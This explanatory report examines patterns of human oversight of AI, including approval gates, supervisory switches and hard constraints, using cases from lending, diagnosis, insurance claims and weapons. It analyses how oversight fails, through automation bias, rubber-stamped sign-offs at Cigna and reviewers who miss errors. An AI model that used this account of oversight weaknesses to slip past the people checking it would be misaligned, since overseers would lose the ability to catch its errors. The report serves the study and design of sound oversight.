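# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and hard-constraint oversight of AI in finance, medicine, vehicles and infrastructure

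## The three patterns and the terms they rest on

Automated systems place trades, score loan applications, flag tumours on scans and drive cars. The people responsible for them have three basic ways of keeping them under control. A person can approve each action before it takes effect. A person can instead watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. The third way is to set a fixed limit outside the system that automatically blocks certain actions.

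A single car can combine all three patterns. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a vehicle that has a human in the loop for lane changes, because the driver must confirm each one. It also chooses its own route around traffic and follows it unless the driver overrules it. In an emergency, it brakes by itself, too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can only adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. If the braking function sits outside the driving software, it acts as a hard constraint on that software. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has to be judged for each function rather than for the car as a whole.

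### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop by the person's causal role rather than their position relative to a loop. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can still prevent, change or override them. If the person goes to lunch, a human-in-the-loop process waits for them to return, while a human-on-the-loop process keeps making decisions unsupervised.

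The definitions settle some unclear cases. A mandatory signature is a gate even if the signer reads nothing, because the output has no force without it. A supervisor who watches a sound decision go through without intervening has no causal effect on that decision, but the watching still has value because the supervisor would have stopped a bad one. When the supervisor does intervene, the result depends on them just as it would on an approver, so the two jobs can feel much the same to the people doing them. The jobs differ when the person does nothing, because the output then goes ahead under a supervisor but not under an approver.

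What happens when an approval request times out is therefore an important choice for designers. A request that is refused if nobody responds is a gate, but the same request on the same screen becomes a switch if it is approved automatically after thirty seconds without a response.

A person who approves every item without thinking is in the loop but protects nobody, and Baum and Laux argue that an attentive monitor with real power to intervene may do better. They also reserve the term "human oversight" for the human-on-the-loop pattern, because a person whom the process needs in order to run is an actor inside it and may lack the distance to judge it. The term's legal meaning is a separate matter.

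Baum and Laux present this as a proposal for how people ought to use the words, and they deliberately skipped a literature survey. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has already adopted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the terms more loosely, counting as human-in-the-loop any arrangement where people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, though a person who labels training data is usually not a gate. The causal distinction holds up well, but the narrow meaning of "oversight" is a little awkward. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Baum and Laux co-wrote, gives as an example of real-time oversight a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Whether that radiologist is a gate or a switch depends on whether the report could have gone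 out without them, and it would be odd if that also decided whether they were overseeing anything. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they treat the overlap as a design problem that can be eased by putting an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation.

### During, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of corrective control by when they happen. Control is synchronous if it happens while the decision at hand can still be changed, however long the review takes. For example, a lender uses synchronous control if it holds the day's decisions overnight so that someone can review them before they go out.

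Asynchronous control, or after-the-fact review, happens once a decision has taken effect. A reviewer reads the daily logs or runs a weekly audit, then adjusts the system's settings or has it retrained. The review can also include repairing the harm. Some faults are visible only through this kind of review. Gaube and colleagues give the examples of model drift, where a system's performance slips over time, and unfairness between groups, which shows up across many decisions but seldom in a single one. Delayed review also lets each reviewer cover more decisions, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* predicts that it will become more common as systems act more on their own.

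Anticipatory control means setting boundaries before the system acts. The person setting them considers whether the whole range of permitted decisions is acceptable and never looks at individual decisions. Baum and Laux distinguish it from ordinary engineering design by requiring that the boundary apply to a live system in a particular setting and that people can revise it after seeing how the system behaves.

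Hard constraints are mostly a form of control in advance, although the limit a person sets is enforced later, when that person may be asleep. The enforcement mechanism has to sit outside the model that makes the decisions. Instructions and training also shape a model beforehand, but they leave enforcement to the model people are worried about. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives everyday examples of hard constraints. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F, and a jet's reverse thrust engages only once a landing-gear gauge registers that the plane is on the ground. Software range checks similarly limit an algorithm's inputs and outputs.

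A hard constraint holds however urgently the operator wants to override it. A warning that the operator can click through is a soft block, which is much weaker, and for the purposes of this report a law is a soft block too. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, applies the phrase "hard constraint" to a national rule requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions, but the interviewee who described that rule expected the legal framework to change rapidly in an active conflict.

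Engineers can build hard constraints in at least two ways, which Manheim (2018) compares. A provable safety envelope keeps the system inside a region proven to be safe, and works only when engineers fully know the system's dynamics. A circuit breaker stops the system and needs no specific model of it, but it does require a safe fallback state, such as a parked car or a halted market, that the system can enter when it cannot continue safely. Manheim considered a human in the loop critical for preventing known failures of machine learning, but also impractical. As a compromise, he proposed an envelope based on rules of thumb, which could change over time and leave room for human oversight.

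### Where the words come from

Before these terms existed, engineers who worked on remote-controlled machines studied what they called supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and the computer runs the machine in between. This suits places where signals arrive late, because the moment-to-moment corrections happen at the machine's end. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), written at MIT, reviewed supervisory control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms and gave the field a ten-level scale of automation. The table follows the version in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, and adds a column for what each level leaves to the person.

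| Level | What the system does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choose among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Choose among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Take it or leave it |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto in time |
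| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Review afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Review afterwards, after asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it calculates a need to | Review what it reports |
| 10 | Acts autonomously | Rely on limits set earlier |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. A system can acquire information at level 9 and choose actions at level 4.

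Baum and Laux object that the move from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although it is one step on the scale like any other. If the person doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Everything up to level 5 is human-in-the-loop, since a person approves or supplies the action. Level 6 is human-on-the-loop with a deadline for objecting, and from level 7 upward the person learns of an action only after it is completed, if at all.

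Another objection, from Shneiderman, is that the scale implies more automation always means less human control. He prefers to plot the two on separate axes and aim for a lot of both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Still, designers kept drawing rules from them. Under the FAA standard, automation of tasks with greater uncertainty and risk should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. That is sensible when there is time to consider a suggestion. An airbag has to deploy too quickly for anyone to approve it, and Shneiderman accepts full computer control for such devices if they are first designed with extreme care and tested extensively.

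The loop terms spread largely through the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2009 the US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that argued for a ban, sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human can override, and those that need no human at all. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive grouped weapons differently. Its term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human supervisor as well as those without one, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

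The weapons debate also showed early on that these terms can obscure whether an operator has enough time to intervene. C-RAM is an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, its operator has about half a second to override it, and few operators care to challenge the machine. The readiness to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence is called automation bias. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an operator, who must give the command to fire almost at once for the interception to work. Although C-RAM's operator can override the system, as Singer describes it, and Iron Dome's must approve its response, the two are in much the same position in practice. Both lack an adequate time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last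 moment at which intervention still helps. For this reason, Human Rights Watch classed weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous.

Machine learning added another meaning, in which the people in the loop are there to improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues trace how these meanings have merged in AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. An agent's user is supposed to prevent accidents, as in aviation, and authorise serious actions, as with weapons, while the user's clicks may also help train the next version. Industry interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop. One of them, speaking about energy, wanted people in the loop at the start, with human control gradually relaxed as confidence in the system grew.

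### Five properties of a decision

How well a pattern works depends partly on confidence in the system. It also depends heavily on the decision being supervised, mainly on five of that decision's properties.

Speed of harm comes first because it can rule out a pattern altogether. A gate delays even the actions a person approves, so it suits only decisions that can wait. A switch works only if the person has time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Shneiderman notes that someone weighing an algorithm's medical or investment advice may have time to reflect and consult a colleague. The decision to deliver a shock from an implanted defibrillator leaves no time for that.

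The number of decisions separately limits human review. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each case gets through 960 in an eight-hour day with no breaks. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would need more than a hundred such reviewers, even if none of the decisions were urgent. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who face this problem because intermediate actions and outputs arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

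The value of after-the-fact review also depends on whether people can undo the result. Runaway trading algorithms have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman observes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. When an agent makes private data public, logs can't reverse the disclosure, so review can only help protect the next person.

A reviewer also has to be able to tell a right output from a wrong one. For Gaube and colleagues, the value of error-catching depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work. Assigning an expert doesn't guarantee this. To explain why, Baum and Laux's taxonomy also classifies oversight by whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. They call it complementary intelligence when the person could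 have, as with a radiologist who reads the mammogram and knows the patient's history. They call it hybrid intelligence when the person depends on the machine, as with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay. Either kind can occur with a gate or a switch. In another of their examples, an intensive-care clinician has supervised an early-warning system for so long that they have absorbed its way of assessing risk. The clinician can still override any alert, but the judgement behind the override now comes partly from the system, which makes it a poor check on the system's blind spots.

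The last property is whether anyone can state what is unacceptable as a measurable limit. A cheap sensor can enforce a limit such as "above 600°F". Human Rights Watch gives a contrasting example, in which a soldier has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant by understanding what the other person intends. No sensor can measure intent. When a limit can't be measured, a hard constraint can at best block a rough proxy for it, so it will stop some harmless actions and let some harmful ones through.

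### Errors, false alarms and base rates

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. A system that looks for problems, such as a fraud screen, can err by raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong or by missing a real problem. The FAA standard warns that designers who try to eliminate every miss will probably get frequent false alarms, and that users then ignore the alarms or turn them off.

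How bad this gets depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The screen catches 95 of the 100 and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the honest payments. Two percent of 99,900 is 1,998, so the bank's staff receive 2,093 alarms in total. Only about one in 22 is real, and staff will quickly learn that most alarms are false.

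Human reviewers err in both directions too. Their detection rate is the share of the system's errors that they notice and correct. They can also spoil outputs that were right. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, and the reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, then the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If a system is wrong 1 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors without spoiling any correct outputs, the final error rate falls to 0.4 percent. If the reviewer also wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct outputs, the error rate rises to about 1.4 percent, worse than with no reviewer. The reviewer's benefit disappears once about 0.6 percent of correct outputs are spoiled. This threshold is lower for better systems because they produce more correct outputs that can be spoiled. The calculation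 assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which is rarely true. For example, a hospital may accept several needless follow-up scans for one cancer caught.

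## Human approval before an action takes effect

How often a reviewer catches errors and how often they spoil correct outputs both depend on what they are shown, what evidence comes with it and what they can do about it, so neither rate is a fixed trait of the person.

g-AMIE, a Google research system, interviews patients by text chat and then drafts a diagnosis and next steps. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it with actors playing the patients, and a primary care doctor had to sign off each plan before it went out. In an invented but ordinary lending case, a model recommends turning an applicant down, and the refusal letter stays in a queue until an underwriter, the employee who decides on credit, approves it.

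### One approval, step by step

Someone first has to decide which actions need approval. g-AMIE chats with patients without a doctor present, and only "individualized medical advice" needs approval, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate AI agent screens each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times. Even people find the distinction hard to make, and three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI consultations reached only 80 percent agreement on what counted as advice. The lender has a similar problem. If refusals need a signature but requests for more documents don't, the model can keep requesting payslips until the applicant gives up, without an underwriter ever seeing the file.

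The system then submits its work to a reviewer. g-AMIE drafts the message to the patient and writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical record of what the patient reports, any measurable findings, the assessment and the plan. The lender's model submits a score, a recommendation to refuse and perhaps its main reasons. Both give the reviewer a finished answer, so the easiest thing to do is agree.

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what they can see besides the AI's output. The ten doctors who helped design g-AMIE's review screen all wanted access to the full conversation transcript, because a note can be coherent and still wrong. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's upper right abdominal pain and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor reading only the note could not have noticed the mistake. Similarly, an underwriter who sees only a score and the words "income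 too low" can't tell that the model misread a payslip without seeing the payslip.

The order in which reviewers read the material also matters. g-AMIE's screen puts the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, so a doctor can read the diagnosis before the conversation. The lender could instead hide the model's recommendation until the underwriter has entered their own decision. This gives some protection against automation bias, but the underwriter has to work through every file from scratch, which uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. Hiding the recommendation on only a random sample of files would take less time and still let the lender estimate how often its underwriters disagree with the model when they haven't seen its recommendation.

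Reviewers usually have some mix of the powers to accept, edit, reject and escalate. g-AMIE's reviewers could edit every part of the note and the drafted message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews, the doctors asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, scheduling tests or calling an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues accept that the doctors might have decided differently with better ways to reach the patient. An underwriter who can only approve or reject a refusal is similarly limited, since the sensible answer may be a smaller loan. Tired staff will also approve more if approving takes one click and overruling takes a written justification.

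Finally, the reviewer may do nothing. g-AMIE's message then stays unsent, as an approval gate requires, but this is safe only if the case can wait. A delay could harm a patient who needs hospital care. A loan applicant whose house purchase falls through during the wait has in effect been refused without anyone deciding to refuse the loan. An approval queue therefore needs a deadline, after which overdue cases go to a second person.

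### When review lowers the error rate

All this effort pays off only if the reviewer repairs more outputs than they ruin. With *e*, *d* and *f* standing as before for the system's error rate, the detection rate and the spoiling rate, the error rate after review has to be lower than *e*:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*

Subtracting *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves

(1 − *e*)*f* < *e*·*d*

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes from correct to incorrect, and the right side is the share they change from incorrect to correct. An error counts towards *d* only if the reviewer replaces it with something correct, so replacing one wrong diagnosis with another does not count.

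Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 5 percent of them wrong. The underwriters correct 60 percent of the 500 errors, which leaves 200. They also wrongly change 2 percent of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 190. The total falls to 390 errors, or 3.9 percent. This is a modest improvement, equal to one error avoided for about every 91 files the staff read.

The lender then buys a better model, which is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, or 100 out of 10,000. Its remaining errors are subtler, so the underwriters now catch 40 of them and miss 60. They have also become more reluctant to overrule the model, and wrongly overrule only 1 percent of its 9,900 correct recommendations, which adds 99 errors. The total is 159 errors, or about 1.6 percent, compared with 1 percent without review.

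Equivalently, review helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The reviewer must be many times more likely to fix a wrong output than to spoil a right one, and the required multiple grows as the system improves and errors become rarer.

| System error rate | Required ratio of *d* to *f* | Highest workable *f* if *d* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
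| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

With the old model, the underwriters needed a ratio of 19 and achieved 30. With the new model, they were more discriminating and achieved 40, but they failed because they now needed 99.

The value of *d* also tends to fall. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, summarises research in which people struggled to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems became more advanced. It also describes a hypothetical case in which doctors who are right 80 percent of the time supervise a diagnostic tool that is right 90 percent of the time, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell when the tool was wrong.

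The formula gives a partial answer. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and they overrule it whenever their own diagnosis differs, then *d* is 80 percent, *f* is 20 percent and the final error rate is 20 percent, the same as if the doctors worked without the tool. To beat the tool alone while keeping *d* at 80 percent, the doctors have to get *f* below 8.9 percent. They would have to accept the tool's diagnosis in more than half of the disagreements where it is right, and still overrule it in every disagreement where they are right. This is hard because they feel equally sure in both cases. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to take a second look, or ask a second doctor, before overruling the tool.

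Human review of a good system can still be worthwhile if the errors it corrects do more harm than the ones it adds. With the better lending model, the underwriters corrected 40 wrong recommendations and made 99 right ones wrong, so the average corrected error would have to do about two and a half times as much harm as the average new one. Whether it does depends on whether you ask the lender or the applicant, because wrongly overturning a refusal costs the lender money, while wrongly upholding one denies the applicant a loan. Any legal rights of refused borrowers are a separate consideration.

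### Doctors signing off AI drafts

In the g-AMIE study, Vedadi and colleagues had the drafts rated both before and after the reviewing doctors edited them. Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to take a history without giving individual advice, then write a note and a message for the patient. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who or what had written them, and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A separate group of 19 doctors then judged the quality.

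g-AMIE's drafts were good. An automated grader found the correct condition at the top of its list in 81.7 percent of scenarios, against 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the early-career doctors. The reviewers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios.

The reviewers' edits improved its diagnostic assessment in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13 (counts converted from percentages). The same reviewers improved 10 of the drafts from nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 of those from early-career doctors. Review contributed most where the drafts were weakest, which is roughly what the inequality predicts.

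Those counts deserve some caution. The raters scored degrees of quality, which don't correspond exactly to right and wrong. Vedadi and colleagues point out that regression towards the mean could explain part of the pattern, since a draft that scores very highly the first time will tend to score lower the second time by chance alone. The reviewers also had no training in the task. They often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the justification for a diagnosis, and the raters may have marked them down for cuts that busy clinicians would welcome.

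The reviewers handled some kinds of error better than others. g-AMIE made up or misstated details at a rate of 12.5 percent, no worse than the human groups' rate of misremembering, and the reviewers consistently corrected these errors. Their edits also improved the recommendations for follow-up, but generally made the choice of tests worse. A plausible explanation is that reviewers can check a detail against the transcript, whereas choosing between two reasonable tests takes judgement, and g-AMIE was already good at that choice. If so, a designer would do better to estimate a detection rate for each type of error than a single rate for the reviewer, and to direct the reviewer's attention to the types they can catch.

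Sign-off saved a modest amount of time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation by a primary care doctor had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a clinic that used the system to see ten times as many patients would need about six times as many doctor hours. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviewing those of human clinicians, probably because its notes were longer, and doctors described the editing as mentally demanding.

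Vedadi and colleagues argue that g-AMIE removes a bottleneck because the doctor can review a case after the chat instead of being available during it. They contrast it with Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. If patients can read a reply before the rating arrives, Mo's doctors are on the loop for that reply. K Health, another telehealth company, is closer to g-AMIE because a chatbot takes the history and a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out. Reviewing later solves the scheduling problem, but it doesn't reduce the hours doctors spend on review, which limit how many cases they can approve as volume grows.

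The study involved no real patients, and g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. Stronger models will probably leave doctors fewer errors to find. It is unclear whether training and a better screen can raise the doctors' side of the ratio as quickly, and the study's 60 scenarios can't settle it.

### Which arrangements financial firms use

Lenders and other financial firms face the same choice at far larger volumes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. According to Prove AI, which builds AI auditing tools, the survey uses four categories: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, fully autonomous, and human support, where the AI recommends and a human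 acts. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, human support is also human-in-the-loop. It makes no difference to the loan applicant whether the underwriter approves the model's refusal or issues a refusal that the model recommended.

The Cambridge researchers describe 17 percent of risk and compliance applications as autonomous systems in production, so a person probably still has some part in most of these applications. That part could range from approving each decision to glancing at a dashboard. Risk and compliance applications include fraud detection, which 57 percent of firms have at least piloted, and credit risk modelling, which 54 percent have. Participants in workshops run by the Bank for International Settlements also reported little appetite for using generative AI or AI agents for high-stakes purposes.

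Some 55 percent of firms, but only 42 percent of regulators, named loss of human oversight as a leading risk, a category that includes staff forgetting how to do the work by hand. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers manual review of AI-generated code close to impossible already, because there is so much of it. All these figures come from volunteers describing their own organisations. The sample leans towards smaller institutions and probably towards AI enthusiasts, so it is a rough guide to what large banks do.

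Even an accurate survey would be hard to interpret, because "human-in-the-loop" can describe different set-ups. Prove AI gives the example of a bank's queue of money-laundering alerts and lists four set-ups that vendors and banks might all call human-in-the-loop. In the first, an analyst approves the handling of every alert, and this is the only one of the four in which a person must approve each action before it takes effect. In the second, an analyst sees only the alerts above some risk threshold. In the other two, the software handles everything, and either a quality team checks a sample or someone signs off the whole batch at the end of the month.

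To tell these set-ups apart, Prove AI proposes reporting a coverage ratio, the share of items that a person actually reviewed. A bank can lower this ratio by raising the risk threshold in the settings, without changing its official description of the control. Prove AI has no data on how common each set-up is, and it has products to sell, but the ratio would be easy to report and hard to dispute. Review time needs to be reported too, because the ratio counts an item someone glanced at the same as one someone studied.

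### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Requiring a person to sign off on every case can provide little oversight, as happened at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software, which is much simpler than a modern AI model, flags claims that don't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the flagged claims to its medical directors for sign-off.

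Former employees said the directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying fifty claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each.

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials over two months, or 100 hours in total. A single director handled 121,000 of them in January and February 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. The table shows what slower reviews would have required, assuming each doctor worked 320 hours over the two months.

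| Time per denial | Hours for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

A doctor who doesn't open the file can't catch an error that only the file would reveal. They will also overturn few correct denials, because they rarely change any decision. The signature satisfied a procedural requirement, but because *d* and *f* were both near zero, review left the list's error rate almost unchanged.

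Cigna had a financial reason to keep review minimal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about the same, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay the claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing more than that would have wiped out the saving. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that manual review was inefficient and would have required hiring many more medical directors.

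Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would. A Maryland physician appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Because so few people appeal, successful appeals are little help in estimating how many of the other denials were wrong.

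Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and don't deny anyone care. The company declined to give further details, and Muney himself said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims.

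Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recording the departure lists two who remain.

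Whether reviews like these satisfy the law was still undecided in late August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence for both this case and a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the California court to set deadlines of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to apply for class certification and January 11, 2027 for Cigna to respond. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027.

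## Why reviewers miss a machine's errors

Cigna's medical directors missed errors because they didn't open the files, but doctors who examine every case also miss a lot. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 recordings of heart sounds to 48 participants, who labelled each one normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. Participants could replay the recordings freely. The researchers told them that the AI had scored 96 percent in validation, but scripted it to be right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the final block, each sound also came with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

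Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was wrong every time by then, so participants caught 58 percent of its errors, and guessing would have caught 50 percent. Participants did worse because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's, not because the recordings became harder. Half of them had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline significantly.

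The participants who deferred to the faulty AI had also overruled a mostly accurate one in the first block. That AI scored 90 percent alone, and with the participants reviewing its answers, the score fell by about nine points. By the error formula in the previous section, they must have changed between 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, depending on how often they caught its one mistake.

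Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

Schlicker and colleagues count all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the result. The participants could not see a patient or check vital signs, and few real faults reduce a system's accuracy from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases. A subtler fault would presumably be harder to notice, though a real clinic would offer more clues.

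### Four things a reviewer has to do

To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the case properly, have evidence that exposes the error, know enough to recognise it, and then overrule the machine. The detection rate is the product of the four:

*d* = *a* × *i* × *s* × *o*

Here *a* is the share of errors that get real attention, *i* is the share of those that the available information could expose, *s* is the share of those that the reviewer has the skill to recognise, and *o* is the share of recognised errors that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who manages 80 percent at every step corrects 41 percent of the errors. Perfect attention would raise that to only 51 percent, which is one reason telling people to be more careful achieves so little.

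Each common cause of missed errors mainly affects one of these steps. Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. They lack evidence when they have only the information the machine had. They lose skills they don't use, and automation bias keeps them from acting on what they know. A cause can affect more than one step, since someone who trusts a machine too much will also look less closely, but separating the steps helps in working out what an experiment measured and what a proposed remedy could fix.

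### Automation bias

The best-known measurement comes from radiology. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. All of the first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

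| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is in effect a detection rate. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. The experiment used no real AI product, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from one. The exact figures won't carry over to a clinic, where far fewer than 12 in 40 suggestions should be wrong.

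Language models can give doctors fluent arguments as well as ratings, on almost any question. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. The group with the faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

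The advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half of the cases contained an error, so if the damage was confined to those cases, it came to about 28 points on each.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes the help doctors missed as well as the harm of being misled. Separating the two requires a comparison with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. The heart-sound participants also fell below their unaided level once the AI had begun to fail. Wrong advice therefore does harm, though the 14-point gap probably overstates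 how much.

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova isolated the bias more cleanly in an experiment they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from human forecasters. The researchers had picked human estimates that closely matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. The students were still less likely to adjust an estimate labelled as the model's.

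The students were also more willing to use the model when they could adjust its estimates. They chose it over the human forecasters 66 percent of the time when they had to hand over the decision completely, and 7 percentage points more often when they could make adjustments. Those who could adjust also felt more confident in their predictions. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for adjustments to the model's estimates alone. A company that wants its staff to accept an algorithm therefore has a reason to let them override it, even if their overrides make decisions slightly worse.

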